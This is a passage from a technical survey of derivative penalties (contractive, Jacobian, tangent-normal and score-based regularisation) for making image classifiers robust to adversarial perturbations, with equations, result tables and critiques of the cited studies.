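$$\sum_{x} \Big( L(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{H+1} \lambda_j \left\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\|_F \Big),$$

where $h_0$ is the input, $h_1$ to $h_H$ are the hidden layers and $h_{H+1}$ is the output. Each term has the same form as the penalty on a single CAE layer, so it adds little computation.

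The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians $J_j$, and

$$\|J_{H+1} \cdots J_2 J_1\|_F \le \|J_{H+1}\|_F \cdots \|J_2\|_F\, \|J_1\|_F .$$

Small layer norms therefore guarantee a small norm for the whole network. But the bound can be very loose. Take two layers with

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

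The first layer passes on only the first coordinate, and the second layer depends only on the second coordinate. Each layer's matrix has norm 1, but their product is zero. Small changes in the input therefore don't affect the network's output, so the ideal penalty would be 0, but the layer-wise penalty is $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$.

A useful classifier may respond to slant in its early features and cancel this response in a later layer, as a manifold tangent classifier can. The layer-wise penalty discourages this, although the ideal penalty does not. It therefore favours networks that discard information early, and Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that it limits the network's capacity.

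### Results on MNIST

Gu and Rigazio measured robustness with the attack that Szegedy and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, the attack searches for a perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$c\,\|r\| + L(x + r,\, l),$$

while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. A larger $c$ gives smaller perturbations that fail more often. Gu and Rigazio used one value of $c$ for each network, chosen to make the perturbations as small as possible while still fooling the network on at least 99 percent of images. The table gives the error on clean test images and the average distortion of the adversarial examples.

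| Network | Clean error, no penalty | Clean error, penalty | Distortion, no penalty | Distortion, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder with 400 features | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The paper defines distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but the figures it reports are probably the square root of that. A mean squared change of 0.084 would equal turning 66 black pixels white, which does not fit the paper's description of the noise as tiny. As a square root, 0.084 corresponds to an L2 size of 2.4, and 0.107 to an L2 size of 3.0.

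The penalty increases the distortion by 8 to 27 percent, but the attack still succeeds on every image. The network with the largest gain makes about 50 more errors on the 10,000 clean test images. The distortions are overestimates, because an attack with a single value of $c$ does not find the smallest perturbation for each image. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes this robustness as reasonable but notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

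Training with random noise raised the distortion almost as much as the contractive penalty did. Without a penalty, the network with 200 units per layer had a distortion of 0.087. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the training images raised it to 0.095, and adding noise to the hidden layers as well raised it to 0.099, with a clean error of 2.0 percent. The contractive penalty raised it to 0.102 with the same clean error. The penalty and input noise together gave 0.108 and a clean error of 2.2 percent. Gu and Rigazio do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the difference between 0.099 and 0.102 may be chance.

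This similarity is expected because training with small input noise approximates a penalty on the Jacobian of the whole network, as it does for a denoising autoencoder. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses the same equivalence to control the sensitivity of networks in general. In practice, unlike the penalty, each noise sample tests only one random direction, so training takes many passes through the data to cover them all.

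### Penalising the loss or the class scores

Penalising a classifier's derivatives is a much older idea than the CAE. Drucker and Le Cun introduced double backpropagation in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. It adds the squared length of the loss gradient, $\|\nabla_x L\|^2$, to the training objective. Each update differentiates twice, first with respect to the input and then, applied to the result, with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, called the method input-gradient regularisation and used it as a defence against attacks.

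Jacobian regularisation instead penalises the gradients of all $K$ class scores. If $f_k$ is the score for class $k$, the penalty is

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\nabla_x f_k\|^2 ,$$

which is the square of the ideal penalty of Gu and Rigazio if the output is the list of scores. The two approaches are related, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x f_k ,$$

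where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, every factor $p_k - t_k$ is close to zero, and the input-gradient penalty almost disappears. The Jacobian penalty stays in force however confident the network is.

An exact computation of the Jacobian penalty needs one backward pass per class, so a thousand passes for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replace them with a random estimate. They draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with one entry per class and use

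$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\; \mathbb{E}_v\, \big\|\nabla_x\, (v \cdot f)\big\|^2 .$$

If there are two classes, with gradients of length 3 and 4 at right angles, the squared length on the right is between 9 and 16, with an average of 12.5. Doubling the average gives the exact value, 25. One random vector per image was enough in practice because the errors average out over a batch. Training took about 1.3 times as long as normal for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for a larger one on CIFAR-10.

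### Results under early attacks

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, derived a link between the Jacobian and the distance to the decision boundary. If the scores are linear near $x$ and $m(x)$ is the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the answer has a length of at least

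$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|_F} .$$

Training networks normally and then adding the penalty in a second phase gave better accuracy and robustness than using it from the start. Penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer instead of the final scores generally gave less robustness.

The main test was DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. The table gives clean accuracy and the average length of the perturbation DeepFool needed to change the predicted class, as a fraction of the length of the image. The cross-Lipschitz penalty applies to the differences between the class gradients.

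| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.0208 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
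| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. It also did best against a single-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount. But on MNIST it did worse than the input-gradient penalty against an attack that changes one pixel at a time.

The MNIST comparison slightly favours the Jacobian penalty, the only one of the three that the table shows with two-phase training. With two phases, the cross-Lipschitz penalty reaches 0.300. The remaining difference is surprising because the two penalties are so similar. If $g_k$ is the gradient of score $k$, then

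$$\sum_{k<l} \|g_k - g_l\|^2 = K\,\|J\|_F^2 - \Big\|\sum_k g_k\Big\|^2 ,$$

so the cross-Lipschitz penalty leaves out only changes that raise or lower all the scores together, which never affect the decision. The advantage of the Jacobian penalty may therefore come from its strength or its exact form in the objective, where Jakubovitz and Giryes used a square root.

Adversarial training is a weak baseline in this table. It hardly increases the distance on CIFAR-10, whereas modern versions raise robust accuracy from almost nothing to well over 40 percent. The MNIST tests of Hoffman and colleagues have the same problem. Jacobian regularisation withstood two iterative attacks better than adversarial training did, but the adversarial training had used single-step perturbations of at most 0.01, while one of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

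### What replaces reconstruction

In a CAE, the reconstruction error keeps the encoder sensitive to every direction along which the data vary strongly. A classifier has no reconstruction term, so its loss preserves sensitivity only to the directions that help it predict the label. The contraction penalty reduces sensitivity to all other directions, whether they are tangent or normal to the data manifold.

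In the earlier linear example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the CAE kept a lighting direction of variance 1 and erased the direction along which two classes sat at $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. Suppose lighting is unrelated to the label. Let $x_1$ be the class direction and $x_2$ the lighting, and train a linear classifier $o = w x_1 + u x_2$ to output $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. With squared error and a penalty of the same strength on the squared Jacobian, the expected objective is

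$$(0.1\,w - 1)^2 + u^2 + 0.1\,(w^2 + u^2) .$$

The minimum is at $u = 0$ and $w \approx 0.91$. This classifier ignores lighting. Its outputs are only $+0.09$ and $-0.09$, but they have the right sign, so it classifies every example correctly.

This is better for robustness than the CAE's approach, because an attacker can no longer use lighting. But it does not restrict the classifier to the directions that the data support, since lighting was the direction they supported best. The two classes are also only 0.2 apart, so no penalty can move the boundary more than 0.1 from both.

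A penalty that is too strong also suppresses the network's sensitivity to the input changes that determine the label. Walker and colleagues explain why this reduces accuracy in piecewise linear networks. If the Jacobian is zero, the scores are constant on each linear piece, so the network cannot distinguish between inputs on the same piece.

### Slopes at the training points

A derivative penalty controls the slope at the training images, but an attack moves an image a finite distance. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats an older objection that such penalties constrain a network only very near the training examples and so cannot solve the problem alone.

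Measurements by Jakubovitz and Giryes support this objection. On MNIST, their penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm at the original images from 0.14 to 0.0315. At the perturbed images that DeepFool found, the norm was 0.055, 75 percent higher than at the originals. Without the penalty, the norm was 34 percent higher at the perturbed images than at the originals. The penalised network is therefore flattest where the penalty applies and gets steeper towards the decision boundary.

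One remedy is to measure the change in the loss over a finite distance. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, first compute the direction $d$ of the loss gradient, then take a step of length $h$ and penalise the square of

$$\frac{L(x + h d) - L(x)}{h} .$$

The finite-difference penalty needs only two ordinary backward passes and no second derivatives. It only approximates the gradient penalty, but the error is useful because it makes the penalty depend on the loss a short distance from the image. If the step size $h$ is as large as the attacker's budget, the method is close to single-step adversarial training, which also evaluates the loss at a perturbed point.

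The choice of penalty should also depend on the norm used to measure the attacker's budget. If the loss is linear near $x$, a perturbation of L2 size $\epsilon$ can raise it by at most $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. For an L-infinity budget, the limit is $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, Wu and Li (2024) show that adding the corresponding Jacobian norm to the loss gives an approximate upper bound on the loss under attack. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows.

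### Small gradients that do not move the boundary

A network can also reduce its penalty without becoming more robust. Suppose a classifier has a single input $x$ and output $s(kx)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid, and the two classes sit at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Increasing $k$ from 1 to 20 reduces the slope at the training points from 0.20 to 0.00000004, because the sigmoid saturates there. A penalty on this slope is then almost zero, but the boundary is still at $x = 0$, as it is for every positive $k$.

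An attack that follows the gradient may now fail, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds $s(20)$ to exactly 1. The computed slope $k\,s(1 - s)$ is then zero and gives the attack no direction. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the term gradient masking for defences that hide useful gradients in this or other ways. They report that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on it, and that other researchers broke them soon after the acceptance decisions.

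Input-gradient penalties are particularly prone to masking because the loss gradient shrinks as confidence grows. For example, with two classes, a margin of 1 and a margin gradient of length 5, the boundary is 0.2 away and the loss gradient has length 1.34. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies the margin and its gradient by 10, so the boundary does not move, but the length of the loss gradient falls to 0.0023.

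Penalising the Jacobian of the scores prevents this trick, because larger scores increase the penalty. But the opposite trick then works, since dividing all the scores by 10 divides the Jacobian norm by 10 and changes no decisions. Only the classification loss, which rewards confident answers, discourages this shrinking. This may partly explain why the fourfold reduction in the Jacobian norm on MNIST increased the distance to the boundary by a factor of only 1.7. Hidden units can also still saturate. In the CAE experiments, 86 percent of the encoder's units were saturated before fine-tuning, so a gradient attack on a network built from such units needs careful checking.

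Masking also occurs in networks trained without any defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked a standard ImageNet network with ten gradient steps per image, and the attack failed on about 25 of 10,000 images. On these images, the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss averaged 0.030, against 3,021 where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that does not use gradients, reduced the accuracy to zero, so these images were no more robust than the rest.

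Adversarial training can fail in a similar way if it uses only a single gradient step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 84.89 percent accuracy on clean images and 0 percent under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. A better single-step method had 51.31 percent accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack but 42.43 percent under AutoAttack, so testing with gradient attacks alone can overestimate robustness by several points even when the defence works.

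### Gradient penalties under AutoAttack

There appear to be no published AutoAttack results for the Deep Contractive Network. The best evidence for penalties of this kind comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who penalised the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss on clean ImageNet photographs. They started with a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, that others had already trained. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at three L-infinity budgets.

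| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The gradient penalty defends the network nearly as well as adversarial training, without training on perturbed images. Each batch takes 63 percent as long as in adversarial training, but two and a half times as long as in ordinary training. A stronger penalty raised accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255 to 52.48 percent but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

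The result depends heavily on the network's activation function. Many networks use the ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With ReLUs, a smaller network trained with the gradient penalty had a clean accuracy of 16.94 percent and a robust accuracy of 6.82 percent. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth alternative, the GELU, raised these figures to 60.34 and 30.00 percent. The choice hardly affected adversarial training, which gave robust accuracies of 31.60 and 32.64 percent. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps from one linear piece to the next, so training steps are not guaranteed to reduce the penalty. Gu and Rigazio used ReLUs in their fully connected networks, as did Jakubovitz and Giryes in their MNIST network, so the early results may understate how effective the penalties can be.

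In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate the gradients of its class scores on the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradient. The network reached 35.02 percent robust accuracy at 4/255. Small shifts of an image also change its pixels most at the edges, so these gradients may have a larger tangent part than those of an ordinary network, but nobody measured this.

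The gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training grows with the perturbation budget, from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 4.54 points at 4/255. This is expected because the penalty controls only the slope at each image.

Penalties can also supplement adversarial training. GradAlign penalises differences in direction between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point nearby, much as the CAE+H penalises changes in the Jacobian. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, single-step adversarial training with GradAlign had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 44.82 percent at 8/255 and 30.05 percent at 12/255. Without the penalty, single-step training from a random starting point reached 43.17 percent at 8/255 but fell to zero at 12/255.

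Layer-wise penalties have also come back into use, though not as a defence. In 960 training runs on images, text, tables and heart recordings, *DREG* averaged 76.70 percent accuracy, compared with 76.27 percent without a penalty. The paper did not test adversarial perturbations and warns against extending its results to them.

### Certified robustness

A certified test proves that no perturbation below a given size can change the network's answer. The proof usually relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number $M$ such that

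$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le M\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. The difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the whole list of scores. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) therefore gives the certified radius as

$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,M} .$$

The bound of Jakubovitz and Giryes is almost the same, but it uses the Jacobian norm at $x$ in place of $M$. A penalty can make that norm small at every training image and still leave $M$ large, because $M$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere. With a margin of 1, a local norm of 0.1 and $M = 5$, their approximate bound is 7.1, while the certified radius is only 0.14.

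Multiplying the largest singular values of all the weight matrices always gives a valid $M$, provided that the activation functions do not amplify differences. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) uses this product and contains a computer-checked proof that it is correct. But the product is loose for the same reason as the layer-wise penalty, since it assumes that each layer responds most strongly to what the previous layer amplifies most. Three layers, each with a largest singular value of 5, give $M = 125$, so even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.06.

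The usual solution is to design networks whose layers have bounded Lipschitz constants. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks. If each layer's constant is at most 1, so is the whole network's, and a margin of 1 certifies a radius of 0.71 after a single forward pass. Like gradient penalties, adversarial training provides no such guarantee (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026), so its advantage over them is only empirical.

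A tighter certificate for an existing network needs a bound that holds only near the given input. Computing the best such bound exactly is intractable for large networks, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), but good estimates are possible. The method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from a trivial bound. A local bound would suit a Deep Contractive Network, whose slopes are small near the training images, but nobody appears to have published a test of this combination.

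## Penalising tangent and normal sensitivity separately

A Jacobian penalty treats all directions alike, while the MTC's tangent penalty ignores the normal ones. Let $P_T$ and $P_N$ be the matrices that project an input change onto the tangent and normal directions at $x$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the classifier. Both penalties are then special cases of

$$\alpha_T \|J P_T\|_F^2 + \alpha_N \|J P_N\|_F^2 .$$

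Equal strengths give the Jacobian penalty, and $\alpha_N = 0$ gives tangent propagation. A defender who sets them independently could suppress normal sensitivity heavily and still let the classifier use tangent directions that distinguish the classes, but would need to know which directions are tangent at each training input. Most later methods get this information from generative models instead of contractive encoders.

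### Tangents from a generator

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image $g(z)$. A discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. If the generated images are realistic, they form a surface close to the data manifold. A small change to one entry of $z$ moves the image along this surface, so the columns of the generator's Jacobian, $G = \partial g/\partial z$, are tangent directions. Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, proposed using these directions in place of the CAE's singular vectors.

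Finding the tangents at a real image $x$ requires the $z$ that generates it. Kumar and colleagues trained an encoder $h$ to find this $z$, but the reconstruction $g(h(x))$ often belonged to a different class from $x$, so its tangents described the wrong object. In their starting design, a discriminator learns to distinguish real image-code pairs $(x, h(x))$ from fake pairs $(g(z), z)$. They added $(g(h(x)), h(x))$ as a second kind of fake pair, which made reconstructions resemble the originals more closely and change class less often.

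The experiments took the tangents from the encoder's Jacobian $J_h$ instead of the generator's Jacobian $G$, because $J_h$ takes less computation. Backpropagation needs one pass per output, and the encoder has far fewer outputs than the generator has pixels. Kumar and colleagues justify the substitution with a lemma. If $h(g(z)) = z$, then $J_h G$ is the identity matrix, and they conclude from this that the rows of $J_h$ span the tangent directions.

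The conclusion does not follow. Suppose the data vary only along the first of two coordinates, so that $g(z) = (z, 0)$, and take the encoder $h(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$. It inverts the generator perfectly, but its Jacobian is $(1, 5)$, which is 79 degrees away from the tangent direction. The lemma holds only if the encoder also ignores normal directions. A CAE's penalty encourages this, but Kumar and colleagues trained their encoder without such a penalty. They did notice that the generator's tangents were more colourful than the encoder's, though both traced the outlines of objects.

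The training loss penalised the squared change in the classifier's output between $x$ and $x + v$, where $v$ was one of 10 tangents, picked at random each time an image came up. The loss could also penalise the change after adding Gaussian noise, which approximates a Jacobian penalty. The table gives the test error in percent, averaged over five runs, for small numbers of labelled images.

| Penalty | House numbers, 500 labels | House numbers, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
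|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.44 | 8.11 | 21.83 | 18.63 |
| All directions | 10.28 | 4.74 | 20.87 | 16.84 |
| Tangent directions | 5.88 | 5.26 | 20.23 | 16.96 |
| Both | 4.87 | 4.39 | 19.52 | 16.20 |

With 500 labelled house numbers, the error with the tangent penalty is slightly more than half the error with the penalty on all directions. In the other columns, the two penalties differ by less than the standard deviation between runs, which is 1.1 to 1.7 points. Kumar and colleagues attribute the small gains on CIFAR-10 to poor reconstructions. They also point out that tangents cannot represent mirroring, because no sequence of small realistic changes turns an image into its mirror image. A competing method that trained on mirrored images had an error of 12.16 percent with 4,000 labels.

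Lecouat, Foo and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Semi-Supervised Learning with GANs*, don't use an encoder. They generate images from random values of $z$ and penalise how much the classifier's output changes as $z$ changes. The $z$ for each generated image is already known, so they don't have to infer it and risk finding one that produces an image of a different class. But the penalty applies only at generated images, so how well it works depends on how good those images are.

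### Virtual adversarial training

A derivative penalty measures sensitivity along directions fixed in advance or chosen at random. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) instead searches for the most harmful small perturbation of each input. Let $F(x, r)$ be a measure of the difference between the predicted class probabilities at $x$ and at $x + r$. The VAT penalty is

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} F(x, r).$$

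VAT uses the network's own prediction at $x$ in place of the correct label, so unlike ordinary adversarial training, it also works on unlabelled images.

At $r = 0$ the difference $F$ is zero. This is its minimum, so its first derivatives are zero too, and for small perturbations

$$F(x, r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ with respect to $r$. The worst direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ and rescaling the result, which amplifies the leading eigenvector more than the others. Two backward passes through the network give the product $Hr$ without computing $H$ itself, and a single iteration is usually enough.

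The penalty is therefore about $\epsilon^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue and does not depend on the others. Suppose that $H$ has an eigenvalue of 16 along a normal direction and 1 along a tangent direction. The search returns the normal direction, with a penalty of $8\epsilon^2$, and making the classifier less sensitive along the tangent would not reduce the penalty. The penalty discourages tangent sensitivity only once the normal eigenvalue has fallen to the same level as the tangent eigenvalue.

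### Two searches instead of one

Tangent-normal adversarial regularisation (TNAR) runs VAT twice for each input, searching once among tangent directions and once among normal ones, and adds the two penalties. Each search has its own radius. Yu, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* and took the tangents from either a variational autoencoder or a GAN with a separate coordinate system around each image.

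In the tangent search, every allowed perturbation has the form $r = G\eta$, where $G$ is again the generator's Jacobian and $\eta$ a small change in $z$. The problem is to maximise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} G^{\top} H G\, \eta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta^{\top} G^{\top} G\, \eta \le \epsilon^2 .$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, whose solution satisfies $G^{\top} H G\,\eta = \mu\, G^{\top} G\,\eta$ with the largest $\mu$. The matrix $G^{\top}G$ converts steps in $z$ into distances between images. Suppose a step in one entry of $z$ moves the image ten times as far as an equal step in another, and the classifier is equally sensitive to both changes per unit of image distance. If the search measured distance in $z$ instead, the first entry would appear 100 times as harmful.

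Each iteration of the search has three steps.

1. Multiply the current $\eta$ by $G^{\top} H G$, using two backward passes.
2. Solve a linear system to undo the multiplication by $G^{\top}G$. A few steps of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products with that matrix, are enough.
3. Rescale the result to length 1.

A true normal search would require $r$ to be at right angles to every column of $G$, of which there are 512 in the CIFAR-10 model. Yu and colleagues found this too expensive to enforce. They require $r$ to be roughly at right angles to only one tangent direction, the perturbation $r_\parallel$ from the tangent search, and maximise

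$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r - \lambda\,(r_\parallel^{\top} r)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strictly the condition applies.

The search for a normal perturbation can return a tangent one. Suppose the eigenvalues of $H$ are 9 and 8 along two tangent directions and 5 along the most sensitive normal direction. The tangent search finds the direction with eigenvalue 9. The normal search then finds the one with eigenvalue 8, which is also tangent, and no penalty falls on the normal direction. In the published pictures, the tangent perturbations follow the edges of objects and the others look like noise spread over the whole image, which suggests that this outcome was not typical.

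### What TNAR does for accuracy

In the two-rings test, the classifier receives 3,000 unlabelled points and three labelled points on each ring. A good classifier's output must change little along each ring but sharply across the gap of 0.2 between them, and VAT penalises both kinds of change. Yu and colleagues report an error of 32.95 percent with the labelled points alone and 23.80 percent with VAT. TNAR reached 12.45 percent with tangents from an autoencoder and 9.90 percent with the true tangents. Adding a term that rewards confident predictions cut the error to 0 with the true tangents but did not help the autoencoder version. The noise level given for the data is probably a misprint, because it would make the rings overlap and an error of 0 impossible.

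The next table gives test errors in percent on real images, without data augmentation. The tangents come from a variational autoencoder.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, 100 labels | House numbers, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 27.69 | 4.28 | 13.15 |
| Tangent part alone | 26.45 | 5.62 | 13.87 |
| Normal part alone | 27.83 | 4.05 | 15.91 |
| TNAR | 23.35 | 3.80 | 12.06 |

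Neither part alone beats VAT consistently, but the two together beat it on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 the tangent part does better alone, and on house numbers the normal part does. Yu and colleagues chose the radii on validation data, and the part that does better alone also got the larger radius. The tangent and normal radii were 5 and 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 and 2 for house numbers, so a single radius for both parts would be a compromise.

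TNAR did slightly worse with the GAN than with the variational autoencoder, although the GAN's images were more detailed. Yu and colleagues conjecture that variety in the generated images matters more than sharpness, because it gives the tangent search more directions to explore.

To explain why VAT's uniform radius is a poor fit, they measured distances between 500 CIFAR-10 images and their neighbours. For most images, the closest image of another class was about as near as the closest one of the same class, or nearer. Most of the nearest neighbours also belonged to other classes, though this is less striking given that nine tenths of all CIFAR-10 images do. The measurements confirm that pixel distance is a poor guide to class, but they count against VAT only if its radius is comparable to these distances.

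These are all error rates on unperturbed test images. Yu and colleagues did not attack the trained classifiers, so they report no robustness result for TNAR's normal penalty, even though it covers the directions that the MTC leaves unconstrained.

### Manifold regularisation under attack

Manifold regularisation is an older way to make a classifier smooth along the data, and one version of it does have results under attack. The original method penalises

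$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big(f(x_i) - f(x_j)\big)^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output and the weight $w_{ij}$ falls quickly with the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$. If the data are dense, each input has close neighbours on the manifold, and the sum approximates a penalty on the gradient along it. No one has to compute a tangent.

Image datasets are too sparse to provide close neighbours for each image. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 could not cover even 16 dimensions, since splitting each dimension in two gives $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ cells. They therefore create neighbours artificially. For each image they draw a random perturbation $\rho$ that changes every pixel value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and they penalise $\|f(x + \rho) - f(x - \rho)\|^2$. They drop the terms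 that compare different images because the weights on those terms are much smaller.

What remains contains no information about the manifold. For small $\epsilon$ the difference is about $2J\rho$, and averaging over the random signs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho \|f(x + \rho) - f(x - \rho)\|^2 \approx 4\epsilon^2 \|J\|_F^2 .$$

This is the ordinary Jacobian penalty, the case $\alpha_T = \alpha_N$. Despite the name, the results are evidence about uniform contraction.

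Jin and Rinard add a second penalty that makes the first more effective. A network with ReLU units is linear on each of many small regions, and the set of active units identifies the region. The second penalty discourages this set from differing between $x + \rho$ and $x - \rho$. If the set is the same at both points, the network is linear on the line segment between them, so the slope at the image holds along the whole segment, which derivative penalties usually do not ensure.

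A CIFAR-10 network trained with both penalties reached 69.95 percent accuracy on clean images. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 40.54 percent under a 20-step gradient attack and 36.90 percent under an extended AutoAttack. With only the output penalty, accuracy was 20.11 percent under the gradient attack and 34.74 percent on clean images. With only the penalty on active units, it was 24.87 percent under the attack and 90.24 percent on clean images. Standard adversarial training was more accurate than the combined penalties, at 45.8 percent under a gradient attack and 87.3 percent on clean images, but it takes about 80 hours, compared with 3 hours for the penalties. For a much smaller network, Jin and Rinard also proved that, on 21.04 percent of the test images, no perturbation within the budget changes the network's correct answer.

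### The score as a substitute for tangents

The score, the gradient of the log density, gives another way to tell tangent directions from normal ones, because near a thin manifold it points mostly in the normal direction. Kozyra and Reinert use this in *TASER* (Task-Aware Stein Regularisation), which needs neither a list of tangents nor a search for the worst perturbation.

TASER works with a single number $f(x)$ computed from the network's output, such as the probability of the predicted class. If $s(x)$ is the score, the method computes

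$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \Delta f(x) + s(x)^{\top} \nabla f(x)$$

at each training input and penalises the average of its square. The Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to each input coordinate. The other term is the slope of $f$ in the direction of the score, multiplied by the length of the score. For any well-behaved $f$, the quantity $\mathcal{L}f$ averages to zero over the data, so the penalty is its variance.

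TASERLight is a variant of TASER that drops the Laplacian and penalises only the variance of $s(x)^{\top}\nabla f(x)$. It needs only first derivatives and takes about as long as a Jacobian penalty. Full TASER estimates the Laplacian from four random directions per input and takes 1.19 to 3.75 times as long as TASERLight.

A linear example shows how the penalty weights different directions. Let $f(x) = w^{\top}x$, and let the data be Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v_j$ along coordinate $j$. The Laplacian is zero and the score is $-x_j/v_j$ along each coordinate, so both variants penalise

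$$\sum_j \frac{w_j^2}{v_j} .$$

With a tangent variance of 1 and a normal variance of 0.01, sensitivity in the normal direction is penalised 100 times as heavily as in the tangent direction. The Jacobian penalty, $\sum_j w_j^2$, weights both equally. The CAE's linear encoder also favours high-variance directions, but it relies on the reconstruction error to preserve sensitivity to them, whereas TASER includes the variance in the penalty.

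In practice the score comes from a model of the data. For the image experiments, Kozyra and Reinert trained denoising networks, which estimate the score of the data blurred by Gaussian noise. They set the noise to a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.03$ and evaluated the score at clean training images. In the linear example, even a perfect estimate of this blurred score changes the penalty to

$$\sum_j \frac{v_j}{(v_j + \sigma^2)^2}\, w_j^2 .$$

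A direction of variance 1 still has a weight of about 1, and one of variance 0.0009 has a weight of 278. But as the variance falls further, the weight falls too. It reaches zero for a direction in which the data do not vary, because a clean image then lies exactly on the manifold, where the blurred score has no normal component. The penalty therefore misses pixels that are black in every training image, which a Jacobian penalty does cover. Those pixels were a source of normal sensitivity in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments.

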